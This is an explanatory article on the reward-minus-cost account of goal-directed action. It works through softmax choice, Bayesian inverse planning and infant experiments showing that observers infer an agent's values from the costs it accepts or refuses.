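# Utility as reward minus cost: explaining goal-directed action and inferring values from it

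## What does it mean to call utility reward minus cost?

A person who wants some fruit has an apple within reach and a banana, which she likes better, on the far side of the room. Whether she gets up depends on how much better she likes the banana and how much she minds the walk. Many models of goal-directed action in psychology, economics and computer science combine these two considerations by subtraction. Each outcome has a reward (R), which is the value the person places on having it. Reaching the outcome has a cost (C), which is what she gives up on the way, such as effort, time or safety. In these models, an option's utility is its reward minus its cost, U = R − C, and the person picks the option with the highest utility.

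The example of the two fruits comes from Liu (2020), *Nature and origins of intuitive psychology in human infants*, a summary of a doctoral dissertation in psychology. Liu uses it to show that a choice alone is not enough to tell what somebody likes. A person who takes the apple may prefer bananas, but not enough to make the walk worthwhile, or she may like the two equally and take the one that is easier to get.

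Suppose the apple is worth 4 to her and costs nothing to pick up, while the banana is worth 6 and lies six steps away at a cost of 0.5 a step. The apple then has a utility of 4 and the banana a utility of 6 − 3 = 3, so she takes the apple. If somebody moves the banana to three steps away, its cost drops to 1.5 and its utility rises to 4.5. She now takes the banana, although she likes each fruit as much as before. An observer can also use the formula in reverse to infer people's values from their choices, and much of the interest in the formula comes from this use.

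### The parts of the formula

The fullest statement of the formula for present purposes is in Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, a review article on how people understand one another's choices. An agent is whatever does the choosing: a child, an adult or, in many experiments, an animated ball. A state is a way the world can stand, e.g. where the agent is and what it is holding. An action, such as a step forward or picking something up, takes the agent from one state to another. A plan, written π, is a rule that gives an action for each state. An agent that follows the plan from a starting state s₀ passes through some intermediate states and ends in a final state sₙ. The reward function R gives every state a number, and the cost function C gives every action a number. The utility of the plan adds up the rewards along the route and takes away the costs:

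U(π) = [R(s₀) − C(π(s₀))] + [R(s₁) − C(π(s₁))] + … + [R(sₙ) − C(π(sₙ))]

Here π(sᵢ) is the action that the plan gives in state sᵢ. In the simplest case only the goal is worth anything to the agent, and stopping there costs nothing. Every reward except the last is then zero, and the sum shrinks to the reward of the final state minus the summed costs of the actions on the way:

U(π) = R(sₙ) − [C(π(s₀)) + C(π(s₁)) + … + C(π(sₙ₋₁))]

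The longer version matters when an agent can collect something along the way. In Jara-Ettinger and colleagues' example, an agent crosses a map of easier and harder terrain towards a destination and may pick up either of two packages, or neither.

Subtracting cost from reward makes sense only if the two share a scale, and it is not obvious that the taste of a banana and the bother of a walk do. The formula puts them on one scale by defining a cost of 3 as whatever sacrifice would leave the agent indifferent between pursuing an outcome worth 3 and leaving it alone. Anything the agent would rather avoid can therefore count as a cost. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues mention time, effort, attention and damage to one's reputation. *Dangerous Ground* (Liu, Pepe and colleagues, 2022), a study of how infants respond to risky actions, adds opportunity costs and perils.

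Subtracting opportunity cost, the value of what an agent passes up, counts it twice, because comparing the utilities of apple and banana already takes the forgone fruit into account. The ranking stays the same, but utilities of 4 and 3 become 1 and −1, so zero no longer marks the point at which a plan is worth carrying out at all.

The formula makes two simplifications. First, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues' cost function depends only on the action, so every step of the same kind costs the same, even though they point out that the first steps of a walk cost less than the last ones. A modeller who wants to include tiredness has to make fatigue part of the state and let cost depend on the state too. Second, the formula assumes that the agent knows everything relevant and that its actions always work. When outcomes are uncertain, expected values replace known ones. If there is an even chance that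 somebody has already eaten the banana, the expected reward of crossing the room falls from 6 to 3. The walk still costs 3, so the expected utility is zero.

### A worked choice, with noise

*Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, *Science*, 2017) illustrates the calculation with a circle that can approach either a triangle or a square. The triangle has a reward of 5 and a cost of 3, so its utility is 2. The square has a reward of 1 and a cost of 2, so its utility is −1. The triangle has the higher utility even though it costs more to reach.

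Doing nothing is also an option, with a natural utility of 0 because it brings no reward and takes no effort. A perfectly reliable agent would go to the triangle every time. If the triangle disappeared, the agent would stay where it was, because Jara-Ettinger and colleagues' agents refuse any plan with negative utility, even when there is no alternative. Setting the utility of doing nothing at 0 also makes the cost of a chosen action a lower bound on the value of its goal. For example, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) note in *What's worth the effort*, a conference paper from the same project, that someone who walks a mile to a coffee shop must want the coffee at least enough to justify the walk.

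Real agents are less reliable than this, and Jara-Ettinger and colleagues trace the unreliability to the agent's estimates of its own utilities, which are inexact. When two plans differ a great deal, a rough estimate is enough to find the better one. When they are close, the agent may waver or pick the worse. The usual way to write this down is the softmax rule, also called Boltzmann choice, which makes the probability of a plan proportional to exp(U/κ):

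p(π) = exp(U(π)/κ) / (the sum of exp(U/κ) over all available plans)

The parameter κ is the choice noise. With κ = 1, the triangle gets a weight of e² ≈ 7.39, the square e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 and inaction e⁰ = 1. The weights add up to 8.76. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about 0.84 for the triangle, 0.04 for the square and 0.11 for doing nothing. A smaller κ concentrates the choice on the best plan, and a larger one spreads it out:

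| Choice noise κ | Triangle (U = 2) | Square (U = −1) | Do nothing (U = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.980 | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 0.844 | 0.042 | 0.114 |
| 5 | 0.451 | 0.247 | 0.302 |

As κ approaches zero, the agent becomes the perfect maximiser again, and as κ grows without limit, each option's probability approaches one third. At any value in between, the agent will sometimes do something that is not worth doing, because the exponential turns every utility, even a negative one, into a positive weight. Higher utilities still get larger weights. Liu and colleagues describe their agent loosely as choosing "stochastically in proportion to its utility", but the probabilities here cannot be literally proportional to utility, because the square has a utility of −1 and no probability can be negative.

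Under this rule, the probabilities depend only on differences in utility, so adding 10 to the utility of all three options would leave them unchanged. The sizes of the rewards and costs have meaning only relative to κ, since doubling them all has the same effect as halving the noise. The rule also assigns probabilities to plans rather than goals. If the circle had a second, equally good route to the triangle, the chance of its ending up there would rise from 0.84 to about 0.92, even though the triangle's reward and cost had not changed. The probabilities therefore mean little until the modeller decides what counts as a separate plan.

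### Three assumptions inside one equation

Liu and colleagues separate U = R − C into three claims, each building on the one before. The first is that agents act to maximise their utility within the constraints they face. The second is that utility divides into reward and cost, and the third is that cost depends on properties of both the agent and the situation. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second, or accept the first two without placing any limits on what costs can be.

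Maximisation rules out an agent that always heads for what it likes best, however hard it is to reach, and one that always minimises effort. It also rules out waste, such as taking a longer path when a shorter one leads to the same place and is no harder. (Softmax choice makes these behaviours improbable rather than impossible.) But maximisation alone excludes fairly little, because almost any consistent set of choices maximises some utility. To exclude more, the theory has to restrict what utility can consist of.

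When utility is divided into reward and cost, moving the banana from across the room to halfway across changes only its cost, and its reward carries over to the new situation. A theory that gives each option a single score for attractiveness can also fit the choice of the apple, but it needs a new score for the banana once the banana moves. We also can't infer that someone likes apples more just because they took the apple, since under this division their choice depends on cost as well as reward.

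Reward and cost are separate, but they still have to be combined. Liu reports that a version of the computational model that represented both but never combined them in a utility function could account for only some of the infant findings. The equation also assigns reward to states and cost to actions, so a banana is worth the same to a person who walked for it as to one who was handed it. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues allow that an action can be pleasant in itself and that an outcome can be costly, but they say that people by default interpret behavior as costly actions leading to rewarding outcomes.

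The remaining assumption, that cost depends on both the agent and the situation, stops the theory from being able to explain every possible choice. If a modeller could set costs afresh for each occasion, she could explain why someone chose an apple today and a banana tomorrow by calling the same walk exhausting one day and easy the next. Tying cost to the length of the path, the steepness of the slope and the strength of the walker prevents this. Cost also can't depend on distance alone, since the same flight of stairs is more costly for a toddler than for her mother. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe a structure that all agents share despite these differences, in which longer distances are costlier than shorter ones, much as two cookies are better than one.

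An observer can often see much of what makes an action costly, such as the height of a wall or the weight of a box, but much less of what makes its outcome rewarding. The observer can therefore use the visible costs to help infer how much the agent values the goal.

### Where the idea comes from

Weighing gains against burdens is a very old way of describing choice, and psychologists who use the formula tend to trace it to much earlier writers. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues cite Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) and John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1863). Liu and colleagues also cite Mill, along with the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli and the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Both articles cite whole works rather than particular passages, and the earlier writers did not all have the same aim. Bentham probably comes closest to the subtraction, since he proposed to judge an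 act by adding up its pleasures and its pains and taking the balance. Mill was defending a standard of right conduct. Smith was largely concerned with how people judge one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, so he anticipated the idea that people have a theory of other people's choices more than any formula for choosing.

The mathematical theory of utility developed separately. Bernoulli argued in 1738 that the worth of a gamble depends on what the money would mean to the person who wins it, and not just on the amount. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions under which a person chooses among gambles as if maximising the expected value of some utility. Their theory has no separate term for cost. A banana with a walk and a banana without one are different outcomes, each with its own utility. U = R − C is therefore a stronger claim than classical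 expected utility theory, because it requires the utility of a banana with a walk to split into a reward for the banana minus a cost for the walk.

In *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958), the psychologist Fritz Heider studied how ordinary people explain what others do. He found that they distinguish what a person is trying to do from what she is able to do, and that they take ability to depend on both her own powers and the difficulty of the task. This is close to the assumption that cost depends on both the agent and the situation. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues say that Heider and the social psychologists Harold Kelley and Roger Brown anticipated their proposal, and that newer computational tools have made it precise enough to test.

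### How people act, and how people think others act

Heider's change of direction matters for every use of the formula. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues offer U = R − C as a scientific account of an intuitive theory that people hold, from early childhood on, about how others choose, rather than as an account of how people actually choose. They call this intuitive theory the naive utility calculus.

Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose everybody in an office buys lunch at the same counter every day out of habit, however long the queue. Subtracting cost from reward would describe their choices poorly. Yet if one of them saw a colleague standing in a long line at a different counter, he might well use the formula to conclude that she must really like the soup there. Conversely, an animal might trade food against effort in line with the formula and have no view about the minds of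 other animals. The two claims therefore call for different evidence. Experiments in which people make their own choices, at some real cost, bear on the scientific theory of action, while those in which people watch somebody else and then make judgments or predictions bear on the intuitive one.

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues concede that, as a scientific account, the mathematics of utility theory fails to predict what people do in many economic settings. They do not think this undermines the intuitive theory, which they compare to intuitive physics. Common-sense expectations about how objects move are too simple by a physicist's standards, but they work well enough at the sizes and speeds of daily life. Similarly, an onlooker who treats her neighbours as maximisers may predict them well even if none of them computes a fine-grained utility. The comparison is fair up to a point, but physics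 has an agreed and much better theory against which to measure the folk version. Psychologists and economists still argue about how people make decisions, so it is harder to tell where the folk theory of choice stops being a good approximation.

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues also suggest why the intuitive theory and the economic one look so alike. Heider thought that young sciences start from common sense, and if he was right, early economists may have been writing down the intuitive theory without knowing it. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT and a co-author of both articles, told MIT News that the basic mathematics of economists' rational choice is very intuitive to babies. But if economists started from common sense, the agreement between the two theories is not independent evidence that either describes human choice correctly. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues believe that common-sense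 psychology is right at its core because people understand one another more often than not. That is plausible for reaching, walking and fetching, although they don't count how often people succeed or fail.

A gap between the two theories can do some harm in ordinary life. Under the intuitive theory, someone who refuses a small favour seems to place little value on helping, since even a modest reward would have outweighed so low a cost. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that this reading may often be unfair. The person who refused may have wanted to help but planned the afternoon badly, or the favour may have been much more costly for them than it would have been for the person who asked.

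## How can an observer work back from an action to a value?

An observer can reason about anything an agent accepts or turns down in the same way as about the refused favour. If the agent maximises utility, acting shows that the reward is greater than the cost, and refusing shows that it is smaller. (When the two are exactly equal the agent is indifferent and could do either.)

Suppose an observer knows that walking costs a woman 0.5 a step, but not how much she likes bananas. If she walks four steps for a banana, its reward must be more than 2. If on another day she doesn't fetch a banana ten steps away, its reward must be less than 5. The reward is therefore between 2 and 5. The observer can narrow this range by putting a banana seven steps away, at a cost of 3.5, and seeing whether she fetches it. Each further test at the midpoint halves the range again, as long as her liking for bananas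 doesn't change.

In *What Could Go Wrong*, Gjata, Ullman and colleagues (2022) used a bracket of this kind in an experiment on danger. Participants saw two pictures of an agent, a red ball with a face. In one it jumped a trench to reach an object, and in the other it declined to jump a trench two units deeper for the same object. All the trenches were equally wide, so the jumps took the same effort and differed only in how far the ball could fall. The experimenters varied the depth of the pair between trials and asked how much the ball liked the object. Adults gave higher ratings when both trenches were deeper, as the bracketing argument requires, but only by 2.8 points on a 100-point scale for each extra unit of depth. Six- and seven-year-olds showed no reliable increase. Adults' answers varied much more when they were told how much the ball liked an object and had to judge how deep a trench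 it would jump. One explanation that Gjata and colleagues consider is that working back from an action is harder than predicting one.

An observer who can't put numbers on the costs can still rank two rewards, but has to see the person refuse something as well as accept something. If a woman walks ten steps for a banana but won't walk ten steps for an apple, the banana is worth more to her, whatever ten steps cost. If she walks ten steps for a banana and four for an apple, the observer can't tell which she values more, because she might have walked ten for the apple too if it had been that far away.

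### Why some choices are more informative than others

Suppose the reward of the banana is a whole number from 1 to 6. If the woman walks ten steps for it, at a cost of 5, the reward must be 6. If she walks four steps, at a cost of 2, the reward could be 3, 4, 5 or 6. If she refuses to walk four steps, the reward must be 1, and if she refuses to walk ten, it could be anything from 1 to 4. An observer therefore learns a lot about reward when someone pursues a high-cost goal or refuses a low-cost one, and much less when someone pursues a low-cost goal or refuses a high-cost one. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues present this pattern as one of the main predictions of the naive utility calculus. It fits everyday judgment fairly well. Someone who takes a biscuit from a passing plate may love biscuits or barely want one, and someone who won't cross town for a biscuit may still be very fond of them.

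The rules for inferring cost mirror those for inferring reward. Here the observer knows how much the agent wants something and infers how hard it is for her to get. If she fetches something she hardly wants, fetching it must be easy for her, but if she badly wants it, fetching it could be easy or quite hard. A refusal is most informative when the reward is large. For example, a toddler who stays at the foot of the stairs when his favourite toy is at the top probably finds the stairs very hard to climb. If he usually ignores the toy, the observer learns little about the stairs from his staying put.

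### From bounds to probabilities

These bounds are too strict for an agent that sometimes errs. If the woman once fetched a banana from ten steps away because she was distracted, the observer would conclude that its reward exceeded 5. If she later refused to walk four steps for a banana, no reward value would be consistent with both actions.

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues avoid this by using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

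P(R, C | actions) ∝ P(actions | R, C) × P(R, C)

P(R, C) is the prior, which is how plausible the observer finds each combination of reward and cost before seeing any actions. It can include general knowledge, such as that most people like sweets and dislike wasting time. P(actions | R, C) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with that reward and cost would do what this agent did. The left-hand side is the posterior, the plausibility of the combination given the actions. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies prior by likelihood for every combination, then divides each product by the total so that the posteriors add up to 1.

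The likelihood comes from running the model of choice forward. The observer supposes a particular reward and cost, works out the utility of every plan, and uses the softmax rule to turn the utilities into probabilities. Different plans can begin with the same steps, so he then adds up the contributions of all the plans that could have produced what he saw:

P(actions | R, C) = the sum over all plans π of P(actions | π) × p(π | R, C)

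The observer applies the theory of choice to every candidate reward and cost, so the inference requires no separate theory of motives. But it assumes that the agent chooses as the theory describes. If the agent actually acts from habit, the procedure will still give an answer, which may be wrong.

The banana gives a small example. Let the six rewards be equally likely at first, let the observer know the cost, and let the woman have two plans, fetching the banana or doing nothing. With κ = 1, she fetches it with probability exp(R − C)/(exp(R − C) + 1). At a cost of 5, a reward of 6 means a utility of 1 and a probability of 0.73 that she acts. A reward of 1 means a utility of −4 and a probability of only 0.02. The observer multiplies each probability by the prior of 1/6 and divides by the total for all six rewards, which is 0.28. If she does fetch the banana, a reward of 6 ends up with a posterior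 of 0.43 and a reward of 1 with a posterior of 0.01. The table gives the posteriors after each of four possible observations:

| Reward | Before any action | Acts at cost 2 | Acts at cost 5 | Refuses cost 2 | Refuses cost 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
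| 5 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| **Mean reward** | **3.5** | **4.1** | **5.0** | **2.0** | **2.9** |

A walk of ten steps, at cost 5, raises the mean inferred reward by 1.5, while a walk of four steps, at cost 2, raises it by only 0.6. The longer walk changes the observer's estimate more because he expected it less. Averaging over the six rewards, he gave her a probability of 0.28 of walking ten steps and 0.72 of walking four. Refusing at cost 2 lowers the mean by 1.5, and refusing at cost 5 lowers it by 0.6. These changes are the same size as those for the walks only because costs of 2 and 5 are equally far from the middle of the range. Swapping reward and cost gives the same numbers. If he knows that the reward is 5 and thinks costs from 1 to 6 are equally likely, a refusal raises the mean inferred cost from 3.5 to 5.0.

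Once the observer allows for noise in the woman's choices, the earlier bounds on her reward are no longer certain. After she walks ten steps, accepting a cost of 5, the observer still assigns a probability of 0.27 to the reward being below that cost. If she accepts a cost of 2 and refuses a cost of 5, the mean stays at 3.5, and the probability that the reward lies between 2 and 5 rises from 0.67 to 0.81. After four such pairs of choices, that probability is about 0.98, provided that her errors are independent of one another.

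The conclusion also depends on what the observer assumes about the agent, so two observers can see the same action, reason correctly, and disagree about how much she likes bananas. If the observer thought she was much less reliable, with κ = 5, the same walk at cost 5 would raise the mean only to 3.8. If he kept κ = 1 but initially thought low rewards were more likely than high ones, with odds of 6:5:4:3:2:1 for rewards from 1 to 6, the walk would raise the mean from 2.7 to 4.4.

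### Predicting the next choice

The observer can use the posterior to predict choices that he has not yet seen. He works out how likely the new choice is under each candidate reward, and averages the results, giving more weight to the rewards he now thinks more plausible:

P(new choice | past actions) = the sum over R of P(new choice | R) × P(R | past actions)

Suppose the observer has seen the woman walk ten steps for a banana and, on another occasion, four steps for an apple. He now sees both fruits at the same distance from her and knows that she will take one. The equal costs cancel out, so her choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Averaging over all pairs of rewards gives a probability of 0.64 that she takes the banana. If he has also seen her refuse to walk ten steps for an apple, the probability rises to 0.73. An observer who ignored costs and only counted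 choices would have no reason to expect one fruit more than the other, because she took each once.

Besides predicting what others will do, an observer can use such estimates to decide whom to learn from. The simulated learner in *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* does this by inferring other agents' utilities from their choices. Copying someone's choices makes more sense if that person wants the same things as the learner.

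### Inverse planning

Cognitive scientists call this method inverse planning, because the observer takes a model of how agents plan and runs it in reverse. An early version in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) accounted for several kinds of inference about goals, but only qualitatively. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) worked the method out in detail and compared its predictions with people's numerical judgments. The 2009 paper likens the problem to vision. Computer graphics turns a scene into an image, and the visual system has to recover the scene from the image, even though many scenes could have produced it. Similarly, many combinations of desires and beliefs could have produced a given movement, so an observer needs prior knowledge to infer them.

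Baker and colleagues' model infers which goal an agent is pursuing, and not how much the goal is worth to it. The agent is a dot that moves around a maze, which they describe as a Markov decision process, i.e. a list of the possible states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the rewards or costs along the way. A step north, south, east or west costs 1 and a diagonal step costs √2, in proportion to the distance. Standing still also costs 1, which gives the agent a reason to keep moving. The costs stop once it reaches its goal. Noise enters at each step rather than once for the whole plan, through a parameter β that works in the opposite direction from κ, so that a larger β means a more reliable agent. Bayes' rule then has the same form as before, with the goal in place of reward and cost:

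P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

In the first of three experiments, 16 adults watched short animations of the dot. When an animation paused, they rated how likely the dot was to be heading for each of three goals, marked A, B and C. In every maze, a wall stood between the dot's starting point and goals A and B. When the wall was solid and the dot went around it, people rated A and B about equally likely, because reaching either required the detour. When a gap in the wall offered a shortcut to B and the dot still went around, they rated B less likely. The dot took the same path in both cases, but the ratings differed because in the second it had passed up a shorter route to B.

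The model fitted these ratings best when it allowed the agent to change its goal on the way. The predictions of this version correlated with people's ratings at 0.97, compared with 0.82 when the goal was fixed. A simple heuristic that uses only the dot's latest move did almost as well, at 0.96, so the overall correlation is weak evidence that people reason about whole plans. Better evidence comes from a small set of trials in which the latest moves pointed equally towards A and B. In those trials, people still favoured A by nearly two to one when the dot had gone around the wall instead of through the gap, which the heuristic cannot explain.

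In a second experiment, participants saw the whole path and judged which goal the dot was pursuing at an earlier point. The version with changing goals again did best. In the third, 23 adults saw paths that passed through the same out-of-the-way spot and predicted whether the agent would pass through it again from a new starting point. Such repeated detours suggest an errand, as when a person regularly goes a few blocks out of her way on the walk home. A version of the model with subgoals, places the agent wants to visit before its final goal, correlated with people's predictions at 0.96, compared with 0.54 for the version with changing goals.

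An observer who infers subgoals can overfit, because enough of them could explain any path. Bayes' rule limits this, because the observer gives complicated goals a lower prior and accepts one only when a simpler goal would leave too much of the path to chance. But no single prior over goals fitted all three experiments. Baker and colleagues suggest adding a level to the model at which observers would infer what kind of goal the agent has. Until somebody specifies that level, the experiments give stronger evidence that people infer goals by inverting a planner than for any particular account of the goals they attribute. Baker and colleagues also set the model's step costs themselves and didn't tell the participants about them. They think people plausibly make the same assumptions, but say that future research should test this directly.

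Jara-Ettinger and colleagues extend the method from inferring goals to inferring the sizes of rewards and costs. In their example, an agent crosses a map and may pick up packages along the way. The observer doesn't know how hard each terrain is to cross or how much the agent wants each package. A single walk to a single object would fit many combinations of reward and cost, but the agent's route narrows them down because the agent passes up some shortcuts and some packages. From one such route, the model infers that the blue terrain is easier than the pink and that the orange package is less valuable than the white. In an earlier conference paper, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues reported that this joint inference fitted people's judgments better than inferring goals alone. According to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, inverse planning models can also closely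 match people's inferences about beliefs, habits and intelligence.

### Picking rare things out of a box

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues argue that costs, which are easy to see when an agent walks or climbs, also explain an inference that at first seems purely statistical. In an experiment reported in *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014), three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet look into a box and take out five toys of one kind, such as red discs. The box held only red discs for some children, half red discs and half blue flowers for others, and only 18% red discs for a third group. The experimenter then showed each child a red disc, a blue flower and a yellow cylinder and asked for the one that Squirrel liked. Over two rounds with different toys, the average number of times children chose the kind the puppet had taken was 0.96 when the box held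 only that kind, 1.29 when it made up half of the box, and 1.67 when it was rare. Random guessing would have given 0.67.

The puppet did the same thing in all three cases, so the children must have taken the contents of the box into account. To explain this by cost, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues imagine the contents spread at random over the floor, with some toys near the agent and others far away. An agent that likes all the toys equally will take the nearest ones, which will be a fair sample of the whole. An agent that comes back with only the rare kind must have passed over nearer toys to get them, so it must value the rare kind more.

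The cost of being selective grows as the preferred toy gets rarer. Suppose somebody takes toys at random from a large box, one at a time, and keeps only the red discs. To get five discs, she will handle five toys if all of them are red discs, about ten if half are, and about 28 if 18% are. If each extra toy costs her 0.1 in time and attention, getting five discs in the 18% case costs about 2.3 more than keeping the first five toys. The five discs must therefore be worth at least that much more to her than five random toys. If the box holds only red discs, selecting them adds no cost, so her choice is no evidence that she prefers discs to flowers.

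An observer could reach the same ranking without thinking about cost. If the squirrel had no preference and drew blindly, the chance of five red discs in a row would be about 0.0002 with the third box, 0.03 with the half-and-half box, and 1 with the box of red discs. The less likely blind drawing is to produce the sample, the stronger the evidence of a preference. The children's answers fit this explanation and the one based on cost equally well. The cost of rummaging in a toy box is also small, so the cost account works only if observers think that even a little extra effort needs a reason.

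In *Sensitivity to the Sampling Process Emerges From the Principle of Efficiency*, Jara-Ettinger, Sun and colleagues compared a single model, in which agents act efficiently, with models that use separate systems for spatial and statistical evidence. The single model better predicted people's judgments about both kinds of evidence, even when the researchers fitted the two-system models to the participants' answers, which should have given those models an advantage.

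An agent may take trouble to select something for reasons other than liking it. Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010), in *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, studied what 15-month-olds conclude when somebody takes three blue toys out of a box of blue and yellow ones and shows that they squeak. The infants appeared to expect the yellow toys to squeak as well if blue toys were common in the box, but not if blue toys were rare. A demonstrator who hunts for rare blue toys may do so because she knows the yellow ones don't squeak, even if she has no fondness for blue. An observer can infer from the extra effort that she had some reason for her choice, but he has to work out the reason from the situation.

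## Do people read one another's values this way?

Inverse planning shows how an observer could work out what somebody wants. To find out whether people do anything like it, psychologists show them an agent that accepts some costs and refuses others, then ask what the agent likes or watch for surprise at what it does next. These experiments test how people think others choose, not how people choose for themselves.

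Many of the participants are babies. If a ten-month-old can tell from a hard jump over a wall that the jumper really wanted something, she didn't learn this by making such jumps herself or by asking an adult to explain them, because she can't do either yet.

### What infants expect of an efficient agent

Babies can't answer questions, so researchers measure how long they look. The baby sits on a parent's lap in front of a screen while a short event repeats. In *Dangerous Ground*, for example, Liu and colleagues ended a trial when the infant had looked for 60 seconds in total or had looked away for two seconds in a row. Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect, so a researcher can show them how an agent behaves, then show two ways it might continue, and compare the looking times. But infants also look longer at things that are bright, new or lively, so researchers have to rule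 out these causes before treating a difference in looking times as evidence of what the infants expected.

The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra used this method in the 1990s to study what one-year-olds expect of an agent with a goal. The infants watched an agent jump over a barrier to reach something. The experimenters then removed the barrier, and the agent either made the same jump again or went straight to the goal. The infants looked longer at the jump, as if they had expected the agent to stop jumping once the barrier was gone. A preference for novelty would not explain this, because the infants had already seen the jump and the straight path was new.

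Gergely and Csibra explained this by what they called the teleological stance. On their account, infants assume that an agent takes the most efficient action towards its goal that the physical situation allows. An infant who knows any two of the action, the goal and the situation can then work out the third. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2014), in *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)*, list experiments on each of these three inferences, including some in which infants infer an obstacle they can't see from the way an agent moves towards its goal. The infant doesn't need to credit the agent with beliefs or desires, because the goal can be the state in which the action ends.

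The formula U = R − C makes the same prediction in these experiments. There is only one goal, so every route has the same reward, and the route with the lowest cost has the highest utility. But an infant could expect efficient action without any idea of how much a goal is worth. To test whether infants infer value from cost, an experiment needs at least two goals.

The finding that infants expect agents to act efficiently seems fairly secure. Shari Liu and Elizabeth Spelke tested 20 six-month-olds, who looked for 16.3 seconds on average when an agent jumped needlessly high over a low barrier and for 11.4 seconds when it jumped just high enough. *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research* (Chuey, Asaba and colleagues, 2021) reports a repeat of the experiment over video calls with 27 infants aged 6 to 13 months, who averaged 19.7 and 14.1 seconds. Liu worked on both studies,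 so the second is less independent than a repeat by another laboratory. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* (Woo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites similar findings with infants as young as three months.

### Two goals and three kinds of effort

In a 2017 study in *Science*, Liu and colleagues gave the agent two goals and tested 80 ten-month-olds in three experiments. In the first, the agent was an animated circle, and the goals were two other characters, a square and a triangle. One of them would jump up and make a noise, the circle would turn and start towards it, and a barrier would drop into the circle's path. The circle looked up at the top of the barrier, then either made a cheerful "Mmmm!" and jumped over, or made a neutral "Hmmm…" and went back to its starting point.

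The circle jumped a low barrier to reach the square but refused a medium one. It jumped the medium barrier to reach the triangle but refused a high one. After six trials, the barriers were gone, and the circle stood halfway between the square and the triangle. It looked at each in turn, then repeatedly approached one.

An infant has to use the heights of the barriers here, because the circle had approached the two characters equally often, refused them equally often, and made the same sounds with each. Suppose the low barrier has a cost of 2, the medium one 3.5 and the high one 5. The square's reward is then between 2 and 3.5, and the triangle's is between 3.5 and 5. The ranking doesn't depend on these numbers, since the circle accepted a cost for the triangle that it had refused for the square. An infant who reasons this way should expect the circle to choose the triangle, and should look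 longer when it chooses the square.

If the circle sometimes errs, the observer should be less confident that it will choose the triangle. With choice noise κ = 1 and rewards from 1 to 6 equally likely at the start, one round of these four choices gives an average inferred reward of 3.0 for the square and 4.0 for the triangle. When both are equally easy to reach, the observer should put the probability that the circle chooses the triangle at about 0.66. Further rounds would raise this probability if the observer treated them as new choices, but the observer might instead treat them as replays of the same four.

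The second experiment replaced the barriers with ramps. The circle climbed a shallow ramp for one character and refused a medium one, and it climbed the medium ramp for the other and refused a steep one. In the third experiment, it jumped across gaps in the floor in the same pattern, after the infants had seen a ball roll into each gap and shatter. Infants looked longer in all three when the circle chose the character for which it had done less:

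| Experiment | Infants | Chooses lower-value goal | Chooses higher-value goal | Effect size (β) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s | 0.50 | 0.019, two-tailed |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s | 0.41 | 0.015, one-tailed |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s | 0.40 | 0.018, one-tailed |
| All three | 80 | 27.0 s | 21.6 s | 0.42 | < 0.001, one-tailed |

The effect sizes are in standard deviations. Liu and colleagues analysed the logarithms of the looking times, because a few infants look for a very long time. The overall difference on that scale means infants typically looked about 32% longer at the less expected choice.

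The three kinds of obstacle were meant to separate effort from the visible features that usually go with it. The table shows which features differed between the costlier and the cheaper actions:

| Feature of the movement | Barriers | Ramps | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of path | differed | same | differed |
| Height reached | differed | differed | same |
| Speed | differed | same | differed |
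| Duration | same | same | same |

An infant who judged the circle's preferences by how high it had climbed for each goal would have had no expectation in the experiment with gaps, and one who judged by distance would have had none in the experiment with ramps. Liu and colleagues conclude that infants rely on something more abstract that all the costly actions share, such as force, work or effort.

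They also compared their computational model with a range of simpler ones, and included earlier experiments on infants' expectations in the comparison. The simpler models considered only costs, only rewards, or only particular cues to effort or value. A model that counts choices can explain why infants expect an agent to keep reaching for a toy it has picked before, and a model with only costs can explain why they expect it to take the short way. But only the full model, with abstract rewards and costs, accounted for all the findings. This supports the full model, although Liu and colleagues chose the rival models themselves, and someone else might have included a stronger one.

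### How far to trust the infant results

The samples are small, and two of the three experiments used one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. Doubling the p-values gives 0.030 for the ramps and 0.036 for the gaps, both still below the usual threshold of 0.05. Liu and colleagues had no prediction about direction in the first experiment, where they used a two-tailed test. They then predicted the same direction for the other two before seeing the results. They fixed the designs and sample sizes of all three in advance and formally preregistered the third.

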